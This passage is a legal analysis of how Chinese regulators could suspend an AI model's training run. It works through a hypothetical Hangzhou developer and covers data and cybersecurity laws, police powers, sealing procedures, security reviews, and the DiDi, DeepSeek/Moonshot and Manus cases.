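Article 66 has two levels of penalty. For an ordinary breach, officials order corrections, confiscate unlawful income and order the company to suspend or end service of the apps concerned. A company that refuses to make corrections faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, provincial or national authorities can fine it up to 50 million yuan (about 7.4 million US dollars) or 5% of its annual revenue. They can also suspend the related business, close the company for rectification, have its licences cancelled and bar the managers responsible from senior posts for a time.

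The wording of the first level of Article 66 suits an app better than a training run, so officials would normally have to show that a case was grave to suspend training under the article. A company with no app has no service to take offline, but it would still have to obey an order to stop using the data.

Officials can use Article 63 sooner because it applies during an investigation. They can question people, copy contracts and records, inspect premises and examine equipment. If they have evidence that a company is using equipment to handle personal information illegally, they can seal or seize it once the head of their agency approves a written report. They don't need a court order or a final finding that the company broke the law.

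This power covers equipment "used" for the illegal activity, whoever owns it, so officials could try to seal rented servers that hold the Hangzhou developer's dataset. Training software reads new batches of data from storage throughout a run, so sealing the storage would soon stop the training even if the chips stayed on. Officials would still need evidence about the data, and suspicion that the model might become dangerous would not be enough.

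Jin Xin (金歆, 2026), in *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, describes a more typical case. A Beijing company's app collected details of the other apps that users had installed and removed, even while running in the background. It also asked for unnecessary storage access when users uploaded pictures for AI-generated avatars. CAC officials found that the company had collected more information than it needed. The company had broken both the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The officials ordered corrections, issued a warning and imposed a fine, but the article mentions no suspension.

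### Training data in the 2025 network data regulations

The State Council has added more specific duties in an administrative regulation, the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, which took effect on 1 January 2025 (AppInChina English translation, 2024).

Article 19 requires providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security of their training data and how they handle it, and to take effective steps to prevent and deal with data security risks. This rule on training data is clearer than anything in the three statutes, but it applies only to service providers. The Hangzhou developer, which has no service, could again argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

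Two other articles have no such limit. Article 18 requires anyone who uses automated tools to collect data from networks to assess the effect on the services they visit, and prohibits them from breaking into or disrupting other people's networks. Under Article 24, a company must delete or anonymize personal information that such tools collect unnecessarily or without consent. If that is technically difficult, the company must stop doing anything with the data except storing it and keeping it secure.

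Article 55 sets the penalties for breaches of Articles 18 and 19. Officials first order corrections, issue a warning and confiscate illegal income. If the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they can fine it up to 1 million yuan and suspend the relevant business. A developer that overloads other companies' websites to gather text might therefore face a suspension even if it has never launched a product.

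Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar rule on deletion, which could have a much larger effect on a model. Engineers cannot easily remove someone's telephone number from a model that has learned to repeat it, even if they delete it from the dataset. If the CAC treated the model's parameters as a record of that person's information, it could argue that the developer had to stop all use of the model, including further training. That reading would threaten most large models in China, including those already in service, but the law does not settle whether parameters are personal information.

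### The police power to stop machines

The Computer Information System Security Protection Regulations, which the State Council issued in February 1994, give police a penalty better suited to a training run than any in the newer laws. According to China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Security Protection of Computer Information System of China* (2011), they were last revised in 2011 and remain valid.

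Article 20 allows a warning or *tingji zhengdun* (停机整顿), an order to stop the machines until the operator has corrected the problem. Police can use it in five situations:

- The operator has broken the rules on graded security protection, under which systems need stronger safeguards the more harm an attack could do, and has endangered the system.
- It has not filed its international network connection.
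- It has not reported an incident in time, which Article 14 sets at 24 hours.
- It has received a police notice to improve security and has not done so by the deadline.
- It has done something else that endangers the security of a computer information system.

DigiChina's English translation of the *Computer Information System Security Protection Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (1994) gives this power to the Ministry of Public Security, but the Chinese original gives it to "public security organs" (公安机关), which include local police. Officers in Inner Mongolia, for example, could therefore use it without an order from the ministry in Beijing. The penalty applies to the machines themselves, even if the developer offers no public service and handles no personal information.

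Article 18 lets police bring about the fourth situation fairly easily. When they find a "hidden danger" affecting a system's security, they notify the operator, and if it misses their deadline they can order it to stop the machines. But Article 3 describes security as protection of the equipment, its surroundings, the information in it and its normal operation. A leaking roof, an unlocked server room or a poorly protected network would count as a hidden danger, but a model's ability to help someone make a weapon would not, because it would not threaten the computers that train the model.

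Article 7 comes closer to this concern because it bans the use of computer systems to harm the national interest, the collective interest or citizens' lawful interests. Police might claim that training a dangerous model does this. However, the list in Article 20 does not mention Article 7, and the last item on that list covers only acts that endanger the security of computer systems. An operator could challenge a broader use of the penalty, since Article 26 allows both an administrative appeal and a lawsuit.

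In an emergency, Article 19 lets the MPS issue "special orders" on specific matters concerning the security of computer information systems. The regulations define neither an emergency nor what such an order can require. The ministry could interpret this power broadly and tell data-centre operators across the country to stop certain machines. Because the orders must concern the security of computer systems, such an order would be easiest to justify if a model in training had begun to attack other networks. Wider emergency powers, including restrictions on network communications, come from other provisions.

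The rules for police inspections may soon become more detailed. Digital Policy Alert reports that on 28 December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security closed a consultation on draft rules for inspecting network operators and companies that handle data. The draft relies on the Police Law as well as the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws.

### Whether "relevant business" includes training

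The penalties differ mainly in what officials have to prove before they can stop anything:

| Provision | Breach that allows a stop | What officials can stop | Highest fine on a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | None | Nothing | 10 million yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 69 | Failure to stop banned information, if serious or after refusal | Relevant business, websites, apps or the whole company | 10 million yuan |
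| Data Security Law, Article 45 | Poor data security, after refusal or serious harm | Relevant business or the whole company | 2 million yuan |
| Data Security Law, Article 45 | Breach of core data rules that harms national interests | Relevant business or the whole company | 10 million yuan |
| Data Security Law, Article 46 | Serious illegal export of important data | Relevant business or the whole company | 10 million yuan |
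| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | Grave misuse of personal information | Relevant business or the whole company | 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue |
| Network data regulations, Article 55 | Unlawful automated collection or poor security of training data, if serious or after refusal | Relevant business or the whole company | 1 million yuan |
| 1994 regulations, Article 20 | Endangering a computer system's security, or missing certain filing and reporting duties | Machines | None |

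A regulator could make a good case that the data laws apply to a training run. Training involves reading data in batches and calculating with it, which is "use" and "processing" in the ordinary sense of those words. The data laws have no exemption for research and development like the one in Article 2 of the Interim Measures. Article 28 of the Data Security Law even requires research on new data technologies, as well as data handling, to benefit society and conform to social morals and ethics.

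The exemption in the Interim Measures would not help the developer much against this argument, because it limits only the Measures themselves, and a departmental rule cannot narrow a statute. If the breach lies in the data used to train a model, training is the business most closely related to it. On this reading, an official who found stolen medical records in a dataset could lawfully suspend the training run that used them.

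The case for suspension is much weaker when the developer has handled its data properly. Suppose it has bought licences for its text, removed personal information and protected its systems well, but halfway through the training run its engineers discover that the model gives unusually good advice on making a biological weapon. None of the penalty articles makes this ability a breach. Article 28 is broad enough to cover the concern, but Article 45 penalises only failures under Articles 27, 29 and 30. Officials can raise Article 28 with the company, but they cannot order a suspension for breaching it.

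Officials could try to get around this by acting on a security risk. Article 44 of the Data Security Law, Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law let them call a company in for talks when they see a fairly large security risk, even if it has broken no rule, and then require it to remove the risk. If it does nothing, they can treat its inaction as a failure to fix weaknesses under Article 29 of the Data Security Law and order a correction. If it refuses again, they can suspend the relevant business. Each step has a legal basis only if the original risk concerns the security of data or networks.

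Weak protection of a model's parameters might also be grounds for a suspension order. The parameters are an electronic record, so they fit the definition of data. A theft of the latest checkpoint would therefore be a data leak. Because such a leak could threaten national security, the authorities could add the parameters of very capable models to a catalogue of important data, or treat them as core data. A developer that protected them poorly would then be in breach, and the danger of its model would help to show how serious the breach was.

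But even this would give officials a reason to demand better protection, and the developer could carry on training once it had complied. To halt training permanently under these laws, officials would have to keep finding new weaknesses or claim that no protection was good enough. A court might accept that for a military secret, but it would be harder to defend for a commercial language model when the state's declared policy is to support AI research.

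### The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC began investigating how two leading developers had handled their users' data. The case began with a 154-page report that Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, published on 10 September. Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of sending their customers' requests to Claude and collecting its answers. They could use those answers for distillation (training a weaker model on the output of a stronger one). The seven were Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

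Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, totals the figures in Anthropic's report at about 190 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them and Moonshot for about 23 million. DeepSeek had more than 12.1 million in 14 days in July. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, forwarding what its users wrote without telling them.

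The CAC summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in the report. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* was the first to report this, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Sputnik's *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a Russian state media summary of the reporting, adds that officials went to both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to assess how serious the leak was. The officials feared that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and business data to the United States.

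Stan reported that on 22 September, twelve days after Anthropic's report, the investigation was still open and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. Neither company had commented publicly. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other AI companies had started their own audits by 23 September. None of these reports mentions an order to stop a training run.

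The CAC's choice of targets suggests that it was worried about what the companies had sent abroad. If it had wanted to stop them from training on Claude's answers, Alibaba would have been the obvious first target because it accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. The investigation is therefore poor evidence that Chinese regulators want to restrain AI development, though it is better evidence of how fast they can act once they see a threat to data security. In less than two weeks, they called in seven companies and sent officials into two of the country's best-known AI laboratories.

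If the CAC confirmed the allegations, it could use several of the powers above. Sending users' questions abroad without their knowledge could breach the Personal Information Protection Law. If the questions contained important data, Article 46 of the Data Security Law could apply, and in a serious case the CAC could suspend the relevant business.

The CAC would most obviously suspend the forwarding of requests. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had trained its own software on the replies, so the CAC could argue that forwarding and training were parts of one activity, and suspend both. Moonshot could answer that it had ended the breach by cutting the connection to Claude, and that its remaining training used only data already in China. To stop all of Moonshot's training, the CAC would have to read "relevant business" broadly or fully suspend the company's operations, which would also close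 its chatbot.

### The three laws and the Hangzhou developer

The Hangzhou developer's position depends mostly on what is in its dataset. Suppose Zhejiang's CAC office receives a tip that the developer bought millions of private chat messages from a data broker. Under Article 63 of the Personal Information Protection Law, inspectors can visit the developer's office, copy its contracts and question its engineers. If the company knew it was handling sensitive information, it should also have written an impact assessment and kept it for at least three years. The network logs for the whole two months of training should still exist.

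Once the inspectors have evidence, the head of their agency can authorize them to seal equipment. The dataset is in Inner Mongolia, so they would probably need help from officials there. The data-centre operator might object that other customers use the same storage, but if it cooperates, the run could stop within days of the tip. The developer could ask to remove the messages and continue, but it would have to resume from a checkpoint saved before the run first used them.

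If the dataset is lawful and the only problem is the developer's poor security, suspension takes longer. Officials must first issue a correction order, and the developer can keep training while it tightens access controls and encrypts its files. If only a month of training remained, a 30-day deadline would let the developer finish before officials could order a suspension. Officials could set a shorter deadline, but they would still have to give notice and the chance of a hearing before suspending the training.

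A developer could be forced to stop because its data-centre operator broke the rules, even if the developer itself did nothing wrong. If the operator ignored a police notice about security in the server hall, local police could use the 1994 regulations to order it to shut down the machines. The developer would lose its computing power until the operator fixed the problem or the developer found another cluster.

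Fines alone would be unlikely to make the developer give up. At the invented cost of 90 million yuan for a three-month run, the maximum fine of 2 million yuan for poor data security adds about 2%. The maximum of 50 million yuan for grave misuse of personal information adds 56%, but the developer has already spent 60 million and expects to earn far more than the fine if the CAC later registers the model. Sealed storage or a closed business would deter it more, as would the penalties for its managers, who could each be fined up to a million yuan and barred from running the company.

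## The legal steps behind a formal order and the time they take

To seal the Hangzhou developer's storage or close its business, officials would have to follow one of two procedural statutes. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), or Administrative Penalty Law, covers suspensions that punish a breach. The Congress' *Administrative Coercion Law of the People's Republic of China* (2011) covers temporary sealing and seizure. Both laws restrict which legal texts can create these powers, and they set most of the deadlines.

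### Who may create a penalty

The higher a legal text ranks, the heavier the penalties it can create. Only statutes can create detention, and they can create every other penalty too. State Council regulations can create any penalty except detention, and local regulations can create any except detention and the revocation of a business licence.

Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law gives departmental rules much less power to set penalties. They can add detail to penalties that a statute or State Council regulation already sets, but only for the same breaches and within the same range. Where no statute or regulation exists, they can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, and a penalty with no legal basis is invalid. The State Council sets the maximum for these fines, which probably explains why the CAC's 2026 rules on humanlike AI cap them at 100,000 yuan in ordinary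 cases.

This makes the suspension clause in Article 21 of the Interim Measures legally doubtful. The clause applies only where the statutes set no penalty for a breach, which is where a departmental rule has the least authority. Articles 11 and 12 of the Administrative Penalty Law let State Council regulations and local regulations add penalties that a statute left out, but Article 13 does not let ministries do the same.

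The CAC's April 2023 draft included fines and orders to end a service. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) that the final text dropped both. Orders to end a service would have been the hardest measure to defend under Article 13, and the 2026 rules on humanlike AI raise the same legal problem by bringing them back.

The CAC could probably issue a rule on training in four to seven months, but the rule could not create a new penalty of suspension without a basis in a higher-ranking text. A State Council regulation could create that penalty after public consultation and a written explanation to the legislature. Hangzhou's planned AI regulation could in principle create it too.

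### Penalty or correction

The CAC could defend its suspension clause by arguing that a suspension is only a correction order, which Article 28 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires alongside any penalty. This classification would avoid the limits in Article 13 and remove the company's right to a hearing under the penalty procedure.

Chinese legal scholars have debated for years, mostly in other fields, how to distinguish correction from punishment. Under the usual test, a measure was a penalty if it was a "sanction", meaning that the company had broken the law and the measure added a burden beyond putting things right. Chen Peng, a law lecturer at Xiamen University, argued in *界定行政处罚行为的功能性考量路径* (2015) that neither element works reliably. Chen proposed that courts keep the formal categories but decide disputed cases by weighing what the classification would affect, such as the company's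 rights, effective administration and the burden of extra procedure. On that test, a two-day pause to repair a content filter could count as correction, while a suspension that cost a company most of its income would require the protections that apply to penalties.

During the Covid-19 epidemic, Sun Jin and Yang Jun examined similar orders in *《传染病防治法》行政责令的法律属性和效力* (2020). They found that the legal nature of such orders was unclear and that the orders were confused with penalties in both the penalty law and other statutes.

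The 2021 revision of the Administrative Penalty Law added a definition of a penalty as punishing a breach by reducing a party's rights or increasing its obligations. It also added five types of penalty, according to Guangdong province's guidance for officials (*新行政处罚法理解与适用工作指引*). One of them, a restriction on production or business activities, describes the suspension of a single service quite well.

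But the definition still depends on the idea of punishment. Wang Mingzhe, in *行政处罚与行政罚的关系之解* (2024), likewise describes a penalty as a legal sanction that agencies impose for less harmful unlawful acts. An official can still argue that a suspension is meant to end a breach, not to punish the company. This argument is easier to make about an unregistered service, because stopping it takes away nothing the company was entitled to.

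The wording of the Interim Measures suggests that suspension is a penalty. They allow it in serious cases even if the company has not refused to make corrections. If the only aim were correction, the seriousness of a past breach would matter less than whether it was continuing. The CAC's office in Yinchuan, a city in north-west China, also seems to see such measures as penalties. Its list of powers has an entry for a departmental rule that lets officials suspend a news site's updates, and it classes that entry as an administrative penalty. The entry also includes a fine, however, so it does not settle how the office would classify a suspension alone.

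On balance, a suspension under the Interim Measures looks more like a penalty, and one with a weak legal basis. To stop the Hangzhou developer's training with a penalty, officials would have to use one of the data statutes and go through the full procedure.

### From opening a case to a suspension

An agency begins a penalty case by filing it, which means formally opening it. WilmerHale's *China's CAC Promulgates Administrative Law Enforcement Procedures* (2023) summarises the CAC's own procedural rules, in force since June 2023. CAC offices can file a case after an inspection, a complaint or an assignment from a higher office. Before filing, they can ask questions, inspect and run tests, but they cannot restrict the company's property.

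The main deadline runs from the date an office files the case. Xia Aiming, in *行政处罚立案程序的制度检视及规范建构* (2023), found that the standards for filing are neither uniform nor clear. An office may therefore be able to do much of its work before the deadline starts to run.

The CAC's rules give jurisdiction to offices where a company is registered and where its servers are, so offices in both Zhejiang and Inner Mongolia could take the case. The office that files first keeps the case, and a higher office settles any dispute. A city or county office must report a case involving national security to the level above.

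Other agencies could intervene. The industry ministry, MIIT, has separate penalty procedures, which Mondaq's *Highlights in Recent China TMT Law and Practices* says now cover its whole sector and not just telecoms. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian, researchers at a Ministry of Public Security institute, wrote in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* (2026) that the police, the CAC and MIIT have unclear and overlapping duties over AI-generated content. Disagreement over which agency should handle a case could delay it.

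Under the Administrative Penalty Law, at least two qualified officers must carry out the investigation and show their identity cards. If evidence might disappear, the agency's head can have it registered and preserved. The agency then has seven working days to decide what to do with it, and the company may not destroy or move it in the meantime. WilmerHale notes that this applies to computers, servers and hard drives. If officials held the machines used to train a model, they could interrupt training for more than a week before proposing any penalty.

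Once the investigators propose a suspension, the agency must tell the company what it plans to do and which facts and law it is relying on. The company can reply, and the agency cannot increase the penalty for replying. A company that shows it was not at fault is not normally punished. The Hangzhou developer might try to prove that its data broker deceived it about where the chat messages came from.

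Because suspending a business is a heavy penalty, the company can also demand a hearing. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, it has five working days after the notice to request one, and the agency must announce the hearing at least seven working days in advance. An official who did not investigate the case chairs the hearing. The public can attend unless it involves state secrets, trade secrets or personal privacy, and a hearing about training data might involve all three.

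A legal reviewer must then approve the proposed decision if the hearing concerned the company's major interests. In serious or complicated cases, the agency's leaders must decide together.

The agency has 90 days from filing to reach a decision, unless another statute, regulation or rule sets a different limit. Under the CAC's rules, time spent on hearings and forensic tests does not count. The rules allow another 60 days in complex cases, and a higher office can grant a further "reasonable" extension in extremely complex ones. A company waiting to hear whether it can resume work therefore can't rely on getting a decision within 90 days.

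Officials hand over the written decision on the spot, or serve it within seven working days if the company's representative is absent. The company must comply by the date in the decision. A legal challenge does not normally suspend the order.

The shortcuts in the penalty law would do little to speed up a formal order. Officers can penalize a company on the spot only with a warning or a fine of up to 3,000 yuan. Article 49 requires agencies to punish swiftly and more heavily during emergencies such as a major epidemic, but it sets no shorter deadline and applies only to people or companies that break emergency measures. Officials could use it against a developer that ignored an emergency ban on training, but not to speed up an ordinary data case.

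### If the company refuses to stop

An agency can add 3% a day to an unpaid fine until the total has doubled. It can enforce a suspension itself only if a statute gives it that power. Otherwise, it has to apply to a court under the Administrative Coercion Law.

The ordinary court procedure is too slow to stop a training run with a month left. The agency must wait until the company's time to appeal or sue has run out, and companies usually have six months to sue. It must also send a written reminder and wait ten working days. The court then has five working days to accept the application and usually seven more to rule, or 30 days in all if the order looks plainly unlawful.

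Under Article 59, the agency can ask the court for immediate enforcement when the matter is urgent and public safety is at stake. If the court's president approves, the court must enforce the order within five working days of its ruling. In most cases, officials would probably not need a court, because a developer that hopes for registration has little to gain from openly defying the CAC.

It is less clear how far these procedures bind the CAC. DigiChina argued in 2022 that the CAC may not technically have to follow parts of the penalty law that it has not adopted, because of its place in the party. A draft of the CAC's procedural rules left out the requirement that someone outside the investigation chair the hearing. Even so, DigiChina found that the CAC often complied with administrative law in practice, except for the rules on disclosure. The argument for an exemption is weaker for sealing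 and seizure, because Article 70 of the Administrative Coercion Law extends that law's rules to organisations that statutes or State Council regulations authorise to manage public affairs.

### Sealing and seizure

Coercive measures are much faster than penalties because the company has no right to a hearing first, although it can object when the officers arrive.

The law limits who can create measures such as sealing. Sealing normally needs a basis in a statute. Where no statute exists, a State Council regulation can provide that basis, as can a local regulation for local matters. A departmental rule cannot, so the CAC could not give itself the power to seal AI servers by issuing its own rule.

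Existing powers can be very specific. An enforcement bureau in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, lists only one coercive power under industry and information technology in its *河北雄安新区综合执法局行政强制事项清单* (2025). It allows officials to seal or seize illegal table salt and the equipment and premises used to make or sell it. The CAC can rely on Article 63 of the Personal Information Protection Law for servers that hold unlawfully obtained personal information.

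The head of the agency must approve the measure in advance. At least two officers then go to the site, ask the company to attend, explain their reasons and listen to its objections. They leave a written decision and an inventory. They may seal only property connected with the breach, so other customers' machines in the Inner Mongolia data centre should stay on. The agency must use a milder method if that would be enough, so the developer could offer to disconnect the disputed dataset and let officials copy it.

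In urgent cases, officers can seal property before getting approval, but they must report to the head of their agency within 24 hours. If the head disagrees, they must lift the seal at once. The developer might object that this exception does not cover personal information cases, because Article 63 requires a written report and approval. Officials who expect resistance would be safer getting the head's signature before they travel.

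A seal can last up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can extend it once by up to 30 more if the case is complicated. Time spent on technical testing does not count towards these limits. The agency must tell the company in writing how long the tests will take, but the law sets no maximum for them. Examining a very large dataset could take weeks, so a seal could lawfully last well beyond 60 days. Officials must lift the seal earlier if they find no breach or no longer need it.

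### Two timelines for the Hangzhou developer

Suppose the developer's three-month training run began on 5 May 2027 and is due to finish on 5 August. On Monday 5 July, Zhejiang's CAC office receives the tip about the private chat messages and files a case the same day. The breach looks grave enough for a suspension under the Personal Information Protection Law. With a quick investigation and no use of preservation or sealing, the penalty case might go like this:

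- 6 July: Inspectors visit the office in Hangzhou, copy contracts and question engineers.
- 26 July: The CAC office notifies the developer that it plans to suspend the business.
- 2 August: The developer asks for a hearing on the last permitted day.
- 3 August: The office announces the hearing.
- 5 August: The training run finishes.
- 13 August: The hearing takes place.
- 18 August: After a legal review, the office's leaders decide on the suspension and serve the order.

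The order arrives 44 days after the tip, 13 days too late to prevent the pre-training, but it could still stop the developer from post-training or selling the model. The office has acted well within the general time limit, which expires on 3 October. Even if the investigators had finished in a single day, the developer could have used its right to a hearing to delay the order by about two and a half weeks.

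If the office seals the storage instead, the run stops in the first week:

- 6 July: Inspectors find the purchase contract and learn where the dataset is stored.
- 7 July: The head of the office approves a written report.
- 8 July: Two officers from Zhejiang reach the data centre and seal the storage. Training stops soon afterwards.
- 7 August: The first 30 days end, and the head of the office extends the seal.
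- 6 September: The extension ends, unless testing has added time.

Zhejiang's officers have to travel to Inner Mongolia and seal the storage themselves because an agency cannot delegate its power to seal property. They can ask their local counterparts for help. Alternatively, the Inner Mongolia office could open its own case and seal the storage under its own authority.

If the seal came off on 6 September and the developer could resume from its last checkpoint with lawful data, it would need another 28 days to finish. The model would then be ready on 4 October, about two months late. It would take longer if the developer had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

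Officials would probably combine the two procedures. The seal would halt the run from 8 July while the penalty case continued, and the suspension order could take effect on 18 August, before the seal expired.

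## National security review and emergency powers

Officials need evidence that a company has broken a rule before they can impose a penalty or seal equipment. They can use national security review and emergency law, however, when an activity may harm the country or the public, even if it is otherwise lawful. These are therefore the obvious powers to try against a developer whose data and security meet legal requirements but whose model turns out to be dangerous.

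### How the reviews work

All these reviews are based on the National Security Law of July 2015. Article 59 provides for reviews of foreign investments, "specific goods or core technologies", network technology and construction projects that may affect national security (DigiChina, *National Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2015). It also covers "other major affairs and activities", which could mean almost anything. The law sets no procedure or time limit, and Article 60 requires government departments to conduct reviews under other statutes and State Council regulations. In practice, officials rely on more detailed rules for particular kinds of review.

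The NDRC and MOFCOM lead the national security review of foreign investments. Baker McKenzie's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020) translates the rules, which took effect in January 2021. Investors must file before they take control of a Chinese company in certain important sectors, including key technologies and major internet products. The review office can also demand a filing, and anyone can suggest that it review a deal. The investor may not go ahead while waiting for a decision. The office has 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, 30 for an ordinary review and another 60 for a special review, which it can extend.

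The CAC runs cybersecurity reviews with twelve other bodies, including the MPS, the Ministry of State Security and MIIT. *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (Creemers and Webster, 2022) presents the rules in force since February 2022, which require a company to apply for a review in two situations. An operator of critical information infrastructure (networks whose failure would seriously harm the country, for example in energy or finance) must apply when it buys network products that may affect national security. An online platform with personal information on more than a million users must apply when it wants to list its shares abroad.

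Any of the thirteen bodies can also propose a review under Article 16 if it believes a product, service or data handling activity may affect national security. The party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission must approve the proposal. A review that the state starts on its own initiative is thus formally a party decision, although the CAC's staff prepare it.

The CAC's review office has 30 working days after notifying the company to complete a preliminary review, or 45 in a complex case. The other bodies then have 15 working days to comment. If they disagree, a special procedure adds 90 working days or more, and the party commission must approve the result. A disputed review can take about seven months within the normal limits.

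The Cybersecurity Review Measures do not automatically stop a company's activities during a review, but Article 16 obliges the company to take the steps the review requires to prevent and reduce risks, and it sets no limit on those steps. The review office could tell a developer to pause training without first proving a breach or holding a hearing, and the pause could last as long as the review. A lawyer might object that the Measures are only a departmental rule, which cannot create a coercive measure, but the company would still have to decide whether to defy an instruction that the party commission had in effect approved.

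The Data Security Law adds a review for data handling that "affects or may affect national security". Article 24, in China Daily's translation, makes lawful review decisions final. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) concluded that companies have no remedy in China against such a decision, and noted that the law contains no procedure for reaching one. The 2022 Measures partly supply that procedure, since they cite the Data Security Law and cover data handling. According to Clifford Chance's *China Finally Has Its State Council Level Legislation for Data Security* (2024), the State Council's network data regulations turned the state's general power to review into a duty on companies to undergo review.

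| Review | Who starts it | What must stop meanwhile | Normal length | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | Investor or review office | The investment | Up to 105 working days | None |
| Cybersecurity | Company, or a member body with party approval | Whatever the review office requires | 45 to 60 working days, or up to 150 if the bodies disagree | Rules mention only complaints about reviewers |
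| Data security | The state, with no set procedure | Not specified | Not specified | None |

### Whether a review can reach an unreleased model

If the Hangzhou developer has only Chinese shareholders, the foreign investment rules do not apply to it. If it offered an American fund control of the company in return for paying for the last month of training, officials could hold up the investment, but they could not use these rules to stop the training.

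Cybersecurity review might apply more easily to the hardware used for training than to the model itself. The Measures count high-performance computers, servers, large storage devices and cloud computing services as network products and services. If the authorities had designated the data-centre operator in Inner Mongolia as critical infrastructure, it would need a review before buying chips that might affect national security. Under Article 67 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, officials must order operators to stop using products that have failed or skipped a required review, and fine them between one and ten times the purchase price. Such an order would end every training run on those chips, but it is meant to remove a risky supplier, and the developer could resume training on other machines.

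The Measures are harder to apply to the developer itself. They cover operators of critical infrastructure and "online platform operators", a term they do not define. A company with a popular chatbot could well count as a platform operator, but one with no users is unlikely to. Article 16 is worded more broadly because it refers to data handling activities without saying whose. But the duty to reduce risks during a review falls on a "party", a word Article 2 uses only for the two kinds of operator.

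Article 24 of the Data Security Law has no such restriction, and training counts as data handling. An official could therefore argue that the law already allows a review of an unreleased model if its training may affect national security. The developer would be in a weaker position than under the law's penalty articles, because a review does not require a breach of the law.

The government wrote the review criteria for dangers other than those from AI models. Article 10 of the 2022 Measures lists damage to critical infrastructure, supply disruptions, theft or illegal export of data, and foreign governments' influence over companies listed abroad. A final item covers other factors that could harm infrastructure, networks or data. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might come under that item. A model that gives good advice on making a biological weapon would fit none of the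 listed items, though "other major affairs and activities" in the National Security Law would cover it.

The Measures also do not specify what a review of data handling can decide. The foreign investment rules provide for approval, conditional approval, and prohibition, but the cybersecurity rules mention only a "review conclusion". Officials who wanted to ban a training run permanently would have to assume that such a conclusion can include a ban. The legal case for examining the model and pausing work during the review is stronger than the case for ending the work permanently.

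### The DiDi review

DiDi was the subject of the first cybersecurity review that the CAC announced, according to White & Case's *China Issued New Measures for Cybersecurity Review in 2022* (2022). The review came before the current rules existed, and it remains the best-known example of how much a review can interrupt:

- 30 June 2021: DiDi's shares start trading in New York.
- 2 July 2021: The CAC announces the review and stops DiDi from registering new users.
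- 4 July 2021: The CAC orders app stores to remove DiDi's main app for illegally collecting personal information.
- 10 July 2021: The CAC publishes a draft revision of its review rules.
- 16 July 2021: Officials from seven agencies, including the police and state security, enter the company to carry out the review.
- 21 July 2022: The CAC fines DiDi 8.026 billion yuan and its two top executives 1 million yuan each.
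- 16 January 2023: DiDi resumes new registrations with the review office's consent.

The freeze on DiDi registrations lasted 563 days. The CAC took 384 days to impose a penalty, far longer than the current rules normally allow even for a disputed review. DiDi gave up its New York listing in June 2022, before it knew the size of the fine.

The CAC stopped DiDi's growth but let drivers keep working and people who already had the app keep ordering rides, probably because millions of people used the service every day. An unreleased model has no such users. Stopping its development completely would inconvenience only the company and its suppliers, so officials would have less reason to settle for a partial halt.

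The legal basis was weak because, as Creemers and Webster recall, the rules then in force focused on purchases of network products and services. The rules were then revised, and Creemers translated the draft in *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised, Draft for Comment)* (2021). The final version explicitly covers foreign listings by large platforms, which the earlier rules had not clearly done. It also requires companies to reduce risks during a review, and a freeze on registrations would fit that requirement.

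The legal basis for the fine was the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. The review let the CAC restrict the company while officials looked for punishable breaches of those laws. They could use the same sequence against an AI developer. If a review kept the Hangzhou developer's chips idle for 18 months, competitors would release several generations of better models in that time, and the developer might abandon the training run whatever the review concluded.

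### The order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

In 2026 the NDRC used foreign investment review to reverse the US company Meta's completed purchase of Manus, an AI agent that plans tasks and uses software tools to carry them out. Engineers at a Beijing company developed an early version of Manus, and the business moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in mid-2025. On 29 December 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta. *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case from Chambers and Partners, notes that the parties never disclosed the price, which press reports put at between 2 and 2.5 billion US dollars.

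MOFCOM said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess Meta's purchase of Manus under the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and mergers. On 27 April, the office for foreign investment security review prohibited the investment and told the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) described a one-line statement that gave no reasons.

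Under Article 12 of the 2020 Measures, if the office prohibits an investment that has already taken place, the investor must dispose of its shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes the acquisition as the first completed deal that China had ordered unwound under the Measures. It also explains why officials chose this power over the others they had considered. Export and data controls could not have reversed a change of ownership. Merger review might have, but the competition regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. Under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, nobody can appeal against a security review decision or challenge it in court.

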